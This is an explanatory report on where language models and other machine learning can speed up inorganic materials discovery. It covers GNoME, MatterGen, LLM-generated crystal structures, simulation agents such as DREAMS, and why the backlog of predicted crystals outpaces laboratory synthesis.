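# Language models and the bottleneck in materials discovery: candidates, recipes or laboratory capacity

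## From an idea for a material to a tested sample

Materials discovery is the search for solids with properties that a technology needs, such as an electrolyte that carries lithium through a battery or a semiconductor that absorbs sunlight. Much of the work is on inorganic crystals, in which atoms of a few elements repeat in a regular pattern. For most of its history the field advanced by trial and error in the laboratory. Over the last fifteen years researchers have also learned to calculate the properties of large numbers of crystals before anyone makes them. Machine learning has reduced the computation needed so much that, according to *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025), proposed inorganic crystals now outnumber those known from experiment by more than ten to one.

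Large language models (LLMs), such as GPT and Claude, are AI models that learn mainly from text, and they are newer to materials discovery. They can summarise papers, propose recipes and operate other software. How much they speed up the field depends on which of the several steps between an idea and a product limits its pace.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
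| Proposal | Known crystals, or a model that generates new ones | A candidate: elements and atomic positions | Seconds or less |
| Calculation | The candidate's atomic positions | Estimated energy, stability and properties | Under a minute to days |
| Choice | Many calculated candidates | A short list | Minutes by software, longer with expert review |
| Recipe | One candidate | Starting materials, amounts, temperatures, times, atmosphere, equipment | Minutes to propose, many trials to get right |
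| Synthesis | Recipe and raw chemicals | A powder, pellet or film | Hours to days |
| Identification | The sample | A list of the crystals in it | Minutes to hours |
| Measurement of properties | An identified sample | Conductivity, strength, lifetime and so on | Hours to months |
| Scale-up | A small sample that works | A product | Often more than a decade |

These times leave out queues for equipment and repeats after a failure.

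### One battery material, step by step

A project by Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, went through all of these steps but the last. The aim was to find a solid electrolyte, a solid that conducts ions and could replace the flammable liquid in lithium batteries. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) generated 32.6 million candidates by replacing elements in known crystal structures from a database with others of the same charge, chosen from a list of 54 (*Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing*).

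The standard tool for the next step is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation. Calculating the interaction of every electron with every other exactly is not feasible for a real crystal. DFT instead works with the density of electrons at each point in space and puts the difficult part of their interaction into a formula, the functional, that physicists know only approximately. From the elements and the positions of the atoms, it calculates the crystal's energy and the forces on its atoms. Further calculation gives properties such as the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Software uses the forces to shift the atoms until the forces vanish, which is called relaxation. In *Revealing interstitial energetics in Ti-23Nb-0.7Ta-2Zr gum metal base alloy* (2025), a study of a titanium alloy, one relaxation took up to 24 hours with DFT but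 usually less than a minute with a learned interatomic potential, a neural network fitted to DFT results that returns energies and forces directly. Chen and colleagues used such a potential for the first pass and ran DFT only on the candidates that passed. The whole screen took under 80 hours on about 1,000 rented virtual machines.

Whether a crystal is stable depends on how its energy compares with the energies of competing materials. For compounds of vanadium and bromine, the comparison can be drawn as a graph, with each compound's share of bromine on the horizontal axis and its energy per atom, relative to the pure elements, on the vertical axis. The convex hull is the line that joins the lowest points, bending only upwards and with no point beneath it. A compound on the hull is calculated to be stable. A compound above it could release energy by splitting into the substances at the two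 ends of the segment below. The amount released is the vertical gap, called the energy above the hull, and is usually given in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom (meV/atom).

A crystal's calculated energy above the hull depends on which competing crystals are known. In *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found VBr₅ on the hull when they counted only the vanadium bromides in the Materials Project, an open database of calculated crystals, but 29 meV/atom above it once they added other predicted bromides. They also rechecked 603 distinct crystals that an earlier project had reported as stable, and only 298 still were. DFT errors in formation energies are typically tens of meV/atom, which Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026), in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, put at about the same size as the stability margin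 of most compounds. The usual hull also describes crystals at absolute zero. Prein and colleagues counted 21 forms of silica in the Materials Project within 10 meV/atom of the hull, but cristobalite, which they call the second most common form, was not among them.

Chemists therefore use the energy above the hull as a rough filter. Earlier work cited in *Thermodynamic assessment of machine learning models for solid-state synthesis prediction* (Schlesinger, Hjaltason and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of all experimentally reported inorganic crystals lie on the hull and 90% of the others lie within 67 meV/atom of it. The Materials Project's *Glossary of Terms* treats values above 200 meV/atom as very large but warns that the ceiling differs between chemistries.

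In the electrolyte project, 589,609 candidates passed the stability screen. Further filters kept crystals that contained enough lithium, blocked electrons, withstood battery voltages and let lithium move easily in simulation. Filters for cost, softness and weight left 23. The team took four yttrium chlorides to the laboratory. Three had passed every filter, and the fourth was a predicted new form of a known compound, Li₃YCl₆. All four lay between 15 and 39 meV/atom above the hull, and the learned potential had an average error of about 30 meV/atom, so calling them "stable" overstated the evidence.

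Calculating that a material is stable does not show how to make it. The order in which solids react matters as much as the final product. Pires and colleagues trace the usual route to barium titanate, a common ceramic, from barium carbonate and titanium dioxide. When heated, the carbonate gives off carbon dioxide and leaves barium oxide, which reacts with barium titanate that has already formed to make a different compound, Ba₂TiO₄. This compound must then react with the remaining titanium dioxide to produce the intended barium titanate.

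To make the electrolytes, the PNNL chemists weighed sodium, lithium and yttrium chlorides, ground them together by hand, pressed the mixture into a pellet, sealed it in an evacuated quartz tube and heated it at 450–550 °C for five hours. They handled everything in an argon-filled box to keep out moisture. This method is called powder synthesis or solid-state synthesis. The atoms migrate between touching grains, so the reaction needs heat and time, and oxide ceramics need more of both. Prein and colleagues mixed oxide powders for ten minutes and heated them for eight hours at 965 or 1,030 °C, twelve samples to a furnace load. Their 24 syntheses and the analysis took three days. Eight samples stuck to their crucibles, and seven of the other 16 contained the target. Several of those seven were known compounds that the database had listed as theoretical.

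Many devices need a material as a thin film on a flat support instead of a powder, and several methods form the film directly on the support. In spin coating, a drop of dissolved ingredients spreads over a spinning plate, and heat then turns it into a solid film. Sputtering and pulsed laser deposition knock atoms off a solid target inside a vacuum chamber. Chemical vapour deposition (CVD) grows the film from gases that react on a hot surface. In *Roadmap for High-Throughput Ceramic Materials Synthesis and Discovery for Batteries*, Hinricher, Sokol and colleagues (2026) rate the vacuum methods worst for fast experimentation, because they usually work in batches, take a long time and need expensive equipment. Coating from liquids is faster and cheaper but gives less control over the film's roughness.

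A single heating or coating takes hours, but making a new material can take years because the first recipe seldom works. "A chemist can produce one material, two materials in five years," the MIT materials scientist Basita Das said in 2024, as quoted by Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*.

The powder that comes out of the furnace may not be the intended material. X-ray diffraction (XRD) identifies the crystals in it from the angles at which they scatter X-rays, which the chemist compares with known and predicted patterns. For three of the four electrolyte targets, the pattern showed the long-known form of Li₃YCl₆, in which lithium and yttrium share sites at random. Chen and colleagues could calculate only ordered versions of this form, whose energies came out much too high, and this is probably why the screen did not predict that it would form instead of the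 targets. The fourth sample matched the predicted structure of its target, Na₂LiYCl₆, with a little unreacted lithium chloride left over.

The team then pressed 110 milligrams of the powder between steel electrodes and measured how easily ions moved through it at temperatures from 25 to 100 °C, with a two-hour rest at each. The conductivity of Na₂LiYCl₆ reached 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ siemens per centimetre at 100 °C. The simulated value was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at room temperature, more than fifty times as high, even though conductivity should rise with temperature. Tests of finished devices take longer. Hinricher and colleagues put a lifetime test at weeks or months.

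Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024) reported that PNNL had taken the material as far as a working prototype. Microsoft said the project reached a validated proof of concept within nine months, while the computing took 80 hours. A prototype is still far from a product. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Materials Science*, a public discussion, Gerbrand Ceder of the University of California, Berkeley, cited an older study that found an average of eighteen years from concept to market. Ceder said this was because developers often understand the basic compound but not the imperfections they must control to make it reliably in quantity.

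### Language models and models of crystals

The models that screened the electrolytes were learned potentials, specialised models that predict energies and forces from atomic positions but cannot process the text of a paper. Such models have improved quickly. *ILMlip* (Hänseroth and Dreßler, 2026) reports that on a standard test with about 250,000 hypothetical crystals, the score for identifying the stable ones rose from 0.57 to 0.94 in about three years, where 1 is perfect.

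Some researchers have trained an LLM to write crystal structures as text, as in *PLaID++* (2025), but even there separate potentials estimate whether the crystals are stable. More often, the LLM runs other programs. Pires and colleagues connected a commercial coding assistant, running Claude Opus 5.5, to their database, their potentials and property models, and a table of 17.4 billion possible reactions. They asked it for a cheap, non-toxic solar absorber that nobody had tried in a cell. It made 45 tool calls in under four and a half minutes. It dropped its first pick, SrSnS₂, because the best reaction to make it releases only 6 meV/atom and would probably give a disordered mixture, and chose Sr₂ZnP₂ instead. A specialised model estimated the band gap of Sr₂ZnP₂ at 1.63 eV, and the group's later DFT calculation gave 1.50 eV. With web search alone, the same assistant suggested materials that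 the literature already discusses. Each answer came from a single run, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it suggests that much of the assistant's value here came from the data and models it was connected to.

### What a bottleneck is

A bottleneck is the step where a little more capacity or skill would raise the output of the whole process most. The simplest formula for that output is:

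**useful materials a year = synthesis attempts × share that yield the target × share of those that prove useful**

Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 attempts a year, one in five yields the intended compound, and one in twenty of those compounds proves useful. The laboratory then makes 1,000 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 10 useful compounds a year. These figures are invented for the example.

Doubling the number of candidates still yields 10 useful materials, because the laboratory still makes 1,000 attempts. Doubling the furnaces, with enough staff to run them, gives 2,000 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 20. Recipes that succeed twice as often give 1,000 × 2/5 × 1/20 = 20. If the chemists choose better targets, so that one in ten proves useful instead of one in twenty, the laboratory gets 1,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 20.

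The example assumes that candidates are plentiful, that measurement keeps up, that each success is a different material, and that the extra candidates are no better than the old ones. A generator that proposed more promising crystals would raise the last share, which counts as a better choice of targets. If the laboratory could test the properties of only 200 compounds a year, the number it makes now, then doubling the furnaces or making the recipes twice as good would add 200 untested compounds a year, and the output would stay at 10. Only a better choice of targets would still double the output.

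In the basic formula, a 1% gain in any factor adds 1% to the output, so the bottleneck is the factor that is cheapest to raise by 1%. A success rate of one in five can rise at most fivefold and a usefulness rate of one in twenty at most twentyfold, but the number of attempts can grow for as long as someone pays for equipment and staff. Raising one factor can also lower another, since the candidates that are easiest to make may not be the most useful.

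Materials discovery can be limited by capacity, meaning a shortage of equipment, staff or machine hours, or by knowledge, meaning not knowing which candidate to try, how to make it, or how to interpret a measurement. The usual choice between "more ideas" and "more equipment" leaves out knowledge limits, although two of the three factors in the formula depend on them. Schlesinger and colleagues identify the core bottleneck as a knowledge limit, the inability to predict whether and how a material can be made. Pires and colleagues likewise argue that, because databases and models are fast, the slow step is now judging which compounds are real and how to make them.

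AI might ease such limits without new equipment. In *Synthesizing like a chemist*, Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues (2026) had an LLM extract synthesis knowledge from published papers and propose starting conditions for spin-coated films of Rb₃BiI₆, a compound for which they found no earlier experimental report. They made 36 films this way and another 36 with conditions spread evenly over standard ranges. Nine of the LLM-guided films and three of the others were Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other film was better on one measure of quality without being worse on another. The team ran the comparison only once, and the LLM had also narrowed the ranges, so it is unclear whether the gain came from better starting points or from a smaller search.

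Published papers contain only part of what researchers have learned. Kristin Persson, who founded the Materials Project with Ceder, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that a researcher may fail fifteen times and publish the sixteenth attempt, so LLMs learn mostly from successes. If nobody recorded the failures, someone has to repeat the experiments, which takes furnace time.

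## How candidate materials are generated by computer

The electrolyte project made its 32.6 million candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, the oldest of three methods now in use. Generative models turn a random arrangement of atoms into a crystal, and users can specify a property they want it to have. LLMs can write a chemical formula, or a whole structure, as text. Whichever method is used, other software has to work out which candidates are stable, and this step takes most of the computing.

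### Altering known crystals

By 2023, experiments and calculations together had yielded about 48,000 crystals that lie on the convex hull according to DFT. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) added another 381,000, found with Google DeepMind's GNoME system.

GNoME began each round with known crystals and swapped some of their elements for others. Earlier programs chose swaps by how often one ion replaces another in known compounds, so they favoured common elements. The DeepMind team changed the statistics to allow rarer swaps and let GNoME replace some of an element's atoms instead of all of them. Replacing half the B atoms in a compound A₂B₂X₆ can produce a double perovskite, A₂BB′O₆, in which two different elements occupy the B positions, but replacing all of them cannot. Partial swaps led to 232,477 of the 381,000 new crystals. GNoME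 produced more than a billion candidates in all.

A billion crystals are too many for DFT, so a neural network filtered them first. It represents a crystal as a graph, with a node for each atom and a link between atoms less than 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). Over several passes, the network adjusts its numerical description of each atom according to the atom's neighbours, then combines the descriptions into one estimate of the crystal's energy. A newly altered crystal often has the wrong size for its new atoms, so the team estimated its energy at 20 volumes and used the lowest. The team also trained ten networks and used the median of their estimates. Candidates estimated to be within 50 meV/atom of the hull went on to DFT.

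The DFT results were then added to the training data, and the stable crystals became starting points for the next round of swaps. At first, fewer than 6% of the candidates tested with DFT were stable. After six rounds, more than 80% were, and the network's average error had fallen from 21 to 11 meV/atom. Finding each stable crystal therefore took an average of about 17 or more DFT relaxations at the start and at most 1.25 at the end.

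GNoME also had a route for formulas with no suitable crystal to alter. A network scored each formula without using a structure. For each promising formula, another program generated 100 random arrangements of atoms, and DFT relaxed them. About a third of these formulas gave a stable crystal, so each success took around 300 attempted relaxations.

These hit rates measure stability only against the competing crystals in the Materials Project. GNoME found 2.2 million crystals that were stable by that test. The new crystals also compete with one another, and when the team redrew the hull to include them all, only 381,000, about one in six, lay on it. The team then repeated calculations with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional that takes about five times as long, and 84% of the new two- and three-element crystals remained stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.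 Chemists have since disputed how many of the rest anyone could make or use.

### Asking for a property

A search like GNoME's produces a catalogue of stable crystals, which someone must then look through for useful ones. A generative model can instead aim for a useful property from the start. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's MatterGen, which does this with diffusion, a method also used to generate images. During training, software damages known crystals in small steps by hiding which element each atom is, shifting the atoms at random and deforming the repeating cell. A neural network learns to undo each step. Applying the network repeatedly to pure noise then produces a new crystal.

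The team trained MatterGen on 607,683 calculated structures with at most 20 atoms in the repeating cell. To generate materials with a particular property, the team trained the model further on crystals labelled with that property. It had 605,000 labels for magnetic density but only 5,000 for the bulk modulus, which measures a material's resistance to being squeezed from all sides.

In DFT calculations on 1,024 of MatterGen's structures, 75% were within 100 meV/atom of the hull but only 3% were below the hull. The 100 meV/atom limit is generous, since almost all known crystals lie closer to the hull than that.

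The strongest evidence that models can generate materials with a requested property comes from a test that allowed 180 DFT calculations of the bulk modulus. The goal was to find new crystals above 400 gigapascals (GPa), a range for very hard materials, and the labelled training set contained two examples. MatterGen found 106, while screening existing unlabelled structures found 40. MatterGen's advantage over older methods was less consistent when the goal was only to find stable crystals. In systems of five elements, it found more crystals on the hull from 10,240 samples than element swapping did from about 70,000 or random search from 600,000. With three or four elements, swapping did as well or better.

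For the laboratory test, the team generated 8,192 structures for each of four target bulk moduli. Filters for novelty, stability and the presence of oxygen left 75, from which experts picked four. The chemists succeeded in making one, TaCr₂O₆. Its target bulk modulus was 200 GPa, and DFT predicted 222 GPa. They measured the sample's stiffness by pressing a small tip into it, then converted the stiffness into a bulk modulus using a calculated ratio. Four measurements gave 158 ± 11 GPa, with a maximum of 169. Zeni and colleagues took the maximum as their best estimate because the powder sample probably contained gaps, and so reported a result within 20% of the target. The maximum is about 15% below the target, and the average is 21% below.

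The compound was not new either. In the sample, tantalum and chromium share positions at random. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, pointed out that chemists had described this structure in the early 1970s in a material with equal amounts of the two metals. That material was in the reference data that Zeni and colleagues used to check novelty, and the training data contained three ordered versions of it. Juelsholt also refitted their X-ray data and got Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, which is closer to the known material than to the intended one. Details of the instrument were missing, however, so this composition could be wrong too. The known material has a reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than that of Zeni and colleagues' compound.

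Zeni and colleagues had written software to recognise disordered versions of known crystals, but it missed this one. The databases represent a disordered material, such as Li₃YCl₆ in the electrolyte screen, only as one or more ordered crystals, so a generator can produce another ordering that looks new.

Other groups have since made compounds that generative models proposed. *Structural constraint integration in a generative model* (2026) describes a generator that follows a prescribed lattice geometry. Its developers made two of the predicted compounds, TiPd₀.₂₂Bi₀.₈₈ and Ti₀.₅Pd₁.₅Sb, whose fractional formulas suggest that disorder played a part here too. Most projects stop at calculation. Osama (2026), in *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics*, described one that narrowed 110,000 generated structures to 80 candidate antiferromagnets, four of which were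 stable according to calculations. Labels add to the computation, because each usually requires its own DFT calculation. In December 2026 the Swiss university EPFL announced MatInvent, which needs fewer calculations and less labelled data to target a property, according to Papageorgiou (2026) in *AI designs new materials with fewer calculations*.

### Formulas and structures written by language models

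An LLM can generate a crystal piece by piece as text, with three lengths and three angles for the repeating cell, then one line for each atom giving its element and coordinates. In *Evaluating large language models for inverse semiconductor design*, a project of Northwestern University and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kilic, Wines and colleagues (2026) trained four openly available LLMs further on crystals in this form. The largest had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The team then gave the models the formula and band gap of crystals held back from training. The best model, Mistral 7B, wrote a structure with the right number of atoms in 1,495 of 1,981 cases. The failures included wrong formulas, such as ZrB₈ in place of ZrB₆.

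The team then used Mistral to search for semiconductors with wide band gaps. The team built the formulas itself by combining elements common in semiconductors with others, and asked for a band gap between 2.5 and 5 eV, so the LLM only had to arrange the atoms. This gave 19,000 two-element and 74,000 three-element candidates. A specialised neural network removed those with an estimated energy more than 300 meV/atom above the hull or a band gap below 2 eV. After a search of existing databases and a round of DFT, six candidates remained, at 40 to 260 meV/atom above the hull.

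Only one of the six, Na₃S₂, was dynamically stable, meaning that no vibration of its atoms would grow and change the crystal's structure. Kilic and colleagues note that the instability of the other five could partly be an artefact of the calculation settings. By their more reliable method, only Rb₃S₂, at 3.15 eV, had a band gap in the requested range, and Na₃S₂ just missed it at 2.45 eV. They did not run a diffusion model on the same task, so their result cannot show whether the LLM was the better generator.

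The argument for using LLMs is that they can draw on what they learn from text. Diffusion models work only with atoms and positions, and *CrystalReasoner* (2026) notes that they do not explicitly use written knowledge about compositions and kinds of material. One remedy is to have a language model handle the chemistry and a diffusion model place the atoms. *Lang2Str* (2026) pairs the LLM LLaMA2-7B with a close relative of a diffusion model, and 3.2% of the outputs were stable, new and different from one another. Discarding poor outputs during generation raised the share to about 6%.

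CrysVCD, from MIT, divides the work in the same way but uses a much more specialised language model. In *Enhancing Materials Discovery with Valence Constrained Design in Generative Modeling*, Cheng, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained the language model on chemical formulas rather than prose. Its "words" are ions, each with an element, a charge and a count, and it combines them so that the charges add up to zero. This takes four or five steps, while the diffusion model that then places the atoms needs about 1,000, so ruling out impossible formulas first saves a lot of computation. The team generated crystals, labelled them as stable or unstable and trained the system again on the labels. Afterwards, 85% of its crystals lay within 100 meV/atom of the hull, and 68% were dynamically stable, up from 49%.

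These figures are high, but a learned potential called MatterSim supplied both the training labels and the final scores. If MatterSim's predictions are wrong for some kind of crystal, CrysVCD may have learned to produce it. The charge rule is another limitation. Merchant and colleagues loosened strict charge balance for GNoME because it excludes real compounds such as Li₁₅Si₄. CrysVCD shows that a language model can make a diffusion model more efficient, but its language model was not trained on scientific papers, so the result is not evidence about general LLMs such as GPT or Claude.

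### What the checks cost and how accurate they are

Generating a structure takes little computing time. In Kilic and colleagues' timing test, Mistral took about six seconds per structure on one graphics processor, and at that rate all 93,000 of their candidates would take about a week. Checking them takes much more computation. Mouyang Cheng, who co-led CrysVCD, said in MIT News' *AI helps design new materials that work in the real world* (2026) that testing and validation are "something like 90 percent of the computational cost", and that the process can take weeks or months.

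Learned potentials need less computation than DFT, and the best ones now agree closely with it when ranking crystals by stability. Hänseroth and Dreßler found that a model with only 300,000 parameters scores 0.79 on the standard test, where the top score is 0.94.

The potentials do worse on vibrations, which depend on how steeply the energy rises as atoms move away from their resting positions. A potential can get the resting crystal's energy right but this steepness wrong. Hänseroth and Dreßler tested this through thermal conductivity, which depends on vibrations, using an error measure on which 0 is perfect. Their 300,000-parameter model scored 0.63 and their largest 0.22, against 0.08 for the current leader. Such errors matter for generated crystals because MatterGen's filters and CrysVCD's scores both use a learned potential to test dynamic stability. One of Hänseroth and Dreßler's models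 also predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts, with an average error of 58 °C against experiment.

A potential that reproduces DFT perfectly also reproduces DFT's errors. According to *Errors that matter* (2026), the approximations in the quantum calculation are often the main reason why predictions differ from experiment. Changing the functional moves the calculated band gap of Zn₂F₃, one of Kilic and colleagues' six candidates, from 0.75 eV to 2.20 eV. *Errors that matter* describes a set of potentials trained on several kinds of quantum calculation and calibrated against measured energies, atomic spacings and bulk moduli of simple materials. These potentials estimate how far a prediction may lie from experiment as well as from DFT.

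LLMs have begun to help improve the functionals themselves. In *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (2026), LLM agents proposed new mathematical forms, fitted them to data and tried again after seeing the errors. The agents cut the error by 0.10 to 0.13 kilocalories per mole (roughly 5 meV), while an evolutionary search with about the same number of fits, around 400, failed to improve on its starting formula. The best result, from agents running Claude Opus 5.5, kept its advantage over the established functional ωB97M-V in full DFT calculations. The gain is small and may not carry over to inorganic crystals, because chemists use ωB97M-V mainly for molecules.

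### Agents that run the simulations

Simulations also take up researchers' time. According to *AutoDFT* (2026), a researcher running a DFT calculation typically has to change the algorithm when the calculation stalls and revise the plan when a result is unexpected. Earlier LLM agents wrote the whole plan in advance and followed fixed rules when something went wrong. AutoDFT instead uses an LLM throughout, to set each step's parameters from the previous step's results and to diagnose and repair failures.

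At Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, Vriza, Kornu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agentic AI framework for end-to-end atomistic simulations*, did something similar for molecular dynamics, which tracks how every atom moves over time. Their LLM agents build the starting structure, search the web for a suitable potential, run the simulation and analyse the output to calculate properties such as stiffness, melting temperature and vibrations. In its August 2026 release, *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials*, the laboratory emphasised that the system makes such simulations easier to use and could spread them much more widely. The LLM saves labour and lets people without the training use the method, but the results are only as accurate as the potential it finds.

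Newer agents do more of the research. *ChatAtom* (2026), published in November, turned a single written request into simulations of cracks spreading through copper and aluminium. In a longer run, it generated and tested its own hypotheses. Such work may not require specialised systems. *Harnessing AtomisticSkills for Agentic Atomistic Research* (2026) provides written instructions that let any general coding agent do it, and Pires and colleagues similarly used a commercial assistant. Frontier LLMs can now find new materials by calculation, though only between 1.3 and 4 per run in Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*.

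LLMs can also find candidates among materials that have already been published. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes DREAMS, an agent that searched for metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals of metal atoms and organic molecules, that could capture carbon dioxide from damp exhaust gas. DREAMS retrieved over 400,000 papers, linked them to published crystal structures and kept 64,071 structures that passed its validity tests. Simple rules, such as requiring a minimum pore size and excluding precious metals, cut these to 6,999. A quick simulation of how strongly each gas sticks to the material left 638, and a fuller one left 11.

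Standard programs did all the calculations. The LLM read the papers, planned each stage and checked whether the results looked right. The team tested this checking by planting faults that produce no error message. DREAMS scored 0.92 at telling faulty batches from sound ones, where guessing would score 0.5, and a simpler agent with the same tools scored 0.82. In simulation, ten of the 11 candidates produced purer carbon dioxide than CALF-20, a material already in commercial use. The top candidates came from studies of unrelated topics that a conventional search would probably not have connected. Nobody has tested the 11 for this purpose, but chemists have already made all of them, so a laboratory can start from a published synthesis.

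## The backlog of predicted materials that nobody has made

Unlike the frameworks that DREAMS selected, most crystals that computers propose exist only as database entries, and the databases grow much faster than laboratories can test their contents. How much this backlog matters depends on how many entries describe materials that chemists could make and would want.

### How many there are

Three large open databases, the Materials Project, Alexandria and the Open Quantum Materials Database, each list on the order of 100,000 compounds calculated to be stable, according to *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026). Alexandria had 193,416 of these on 28 October 2026, according to Pires and colleagues, who run it. That was up from 115,535 in early 2024 (*Developments and applications of the OPTIMADE API for materials discovery*,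 2024), a gain of about 29,000 a year. Alexandria also holds more than 400 million candidate structures that its developers have relaxed only with learned potentials.

DeepMind's public list of GNoME crystals has 384,870 entries, slightly more than the 381,000 in the original paper. The Materials Project is adding them in batches, with energies from the more accurate r²SCAN functional, and had added 117,000 by June 2026, according to its *Database Versions*. The lists overlap, and the databases also include compounds that chemists have known for decades, so the totals cannot be added together.

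The main record of what chemists have made is the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), maintained by the German institute FIZ Karlsruhe. It held 335,032 structures in April 2026, about 16,000 more than a year earlier, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD News*. That overstates the number of known compounds, because more than 35,000 of the structures are theoretical, according to FIZ Karlsruhe's *A reason to celebrate* (2026), and many of the others are repeat measurements. *MC3D* (2025) gives a better count. It merged the ICSD with two other collections, nearly a million reported structures in all, and removed duplicates and compounds without a fixed whole-number composition. That left 72,589 structures, about 69,000 of them (95%) known from experiment. GNoME's list alone is more than five times as long.

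In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried 58 targets in 17 days. At that pace it would try about 1,245 targets a year (58 ÷ 17 × 365) and take about 305 years to get through GNoME's 380,000 candidates. Alexandria's yearly growth alone would occupy 23 such laboratories. The ICSD adds about 16,000 entries a year, of which about 12,600 come from experiments, assuming its theoretical entries arrived evenly over the past ten years. If every laboratory behind those experimental entries worked only on GNoME's list, they would still need about 30 years.

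These calculations assume that every structure in the backlog is worth trying to make. The same calculation for Alexandria's 400 million structures gives about 320,000 years, and nobody would propose trying them all. If only a few of the candidates are good, picking them out matters more than working through the backlog faster.

### Why a stable crystal may not form

The convex hull leaves out the effects of heat, including the entropy that stabilises disordered crystals at high temperatures. When two elements share a set of positions equally and at random, the mixing lowers the free energy by *kT* ln 2 per position, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV. GNoME's list includes TbSmSeO₂, in which terbium and samarium occupy separate positions. They make up two of every five atoms, so the ordered crystal would have to be about 30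 meV/atom lower in energy than the mixed one to be stable at 1,000 °C. The two ions have the same charge and almost the same size, so the real difference is probably much smaller.

Temperature can also change the ranking of ordered compounds. Schlesinger and colleagues compared LaNb₃O₉ and LaGaO₃, which lie 31 and 33 meV/atom above the hull at absolute zero. Heating brings LaNb₃O₉ closer to the hull and moves LaGaO₃ further away.

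The ingredients may also prefer to form something else. Schlesinger and colleagues measure this with a score for each recipe, where lower is better:

**Γ = 0.16 ΔG + 0.56 C₁ + 0.28 C₂**

ΔG is the energy change when the ingredients form the target, and is negative if the reaction releases energy. C₁ compares the target with the most favourable competing product, and rises as that product becomes more favourable. C₂ measures how strongly the target reacts with leftover ingredients. The team chose the weights so that the recipes chemists used would score close to the best possible.

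By this measure the niobium compound is much harder to make than LaGaO₃, although it is more stable at its reported synthesis temperature. Its Γ is 102 meV/atom, against 40 for LaGaO₃, because lanthanum and niobium oxides release far more energy by forming LaNbO₄. Chemists have made both compounds, so a high Γ does not mean a material can't be made. But among 2,495 published reactions for three-element oxides, 92% had a Γ below 100 meV/atom.

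The team then used a generative model to produce 2,673 new three-element oxides. Of these, 1,057 lay within 100 meV/atom of the hull, and only 427 of those also had a recipe with a Γ below 100. Three in five of the crystals that passed the stability filter therefore had no selective route by this test. The test considers only recipes with two solid ingredients and no solid by-product, so other kinds of recipe might work for some of them. However, the energies come from a learned potential, which rates generated crystals as somewhat more stable than DFT does.

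Neither the hull nor Γ accounts for how fast materials form or change. A new crystal has to grow from a small seed, and if the atoms barely move at the temperatures where a compound is stable, the compound may never form. Slow movement can also preserve a less stable material. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure but does not turn into it.

Disorder is the best-documented problem with the large lists. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares databases using a model that Jakob, Walsh and colleagues trained on experimental data to predict disorder from a compound's formula. The model classed 80–84% of GNoME's crystals as disordered, against 37–43% for Alexandria, 25–31% for the Materials Project and about 35% for the ICSD. GNoME contains many compounds of four or five elements, which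 are more prone to disorder, but a gap remains among three-element compounds, at 59–65% for GNoME against 35–39% for Alexandria. The comparison favours Alexandria, which Cavignac and colleagues run, though another group built the model.

A predicted crystal that turns out to be disordered may still correspond to a real material, but often one that is already known. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) examined 35 GNoME compounds that the A-Lab had reported making and found that 22 have disordered parent compounds that chemists had already described. The properties calculated for the ordered version also may not apply to the disordered one.

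Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted three-element compounds by arc melting, in which an electric arc melts the ingredients together. Most attempts produced disordered variants or mixtures of several compounds instead of the predicted structure. Some of the compounds that failed to form might have formed by slower methods. Even so, the result fits the calculations, and the team concluded that simple filters could have excluded many of the unlikely targets beforehand.

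### What two chemists found in GNoME's list

The best-known criticism of the list is *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024), by Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They argue that a useful prediction should be credible, meaning that someone could make the material, and novel, meaning more than a trivial variation on a known compound, and should show some evidence of use. They read the first 250 entries in a public sample of 2,047, then drew ten at random from the full list.

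Some entries are not credible. TbSmF₃₀ contains far more fluorine than its metals can bind, and its predicted structure has fluorine molecules trapped inside the crystal. Others have little practical use. The list has 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts, and another 23,529 of technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list.

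Their main objection concerns novelty. Rare-earth metals such as terbium and samarium are so alike that they mix at random in real crystals, as do zirconium and hafnium. An ordered version of such a mixture looks like a new material, as TaCr₂O₆ did. The false ordering also makes a crystal less symmetrical, which shows in the statistics. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME's list, which make up about 34% of entries, lack a centre of symmetry. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it accounts for about 1% of structures.

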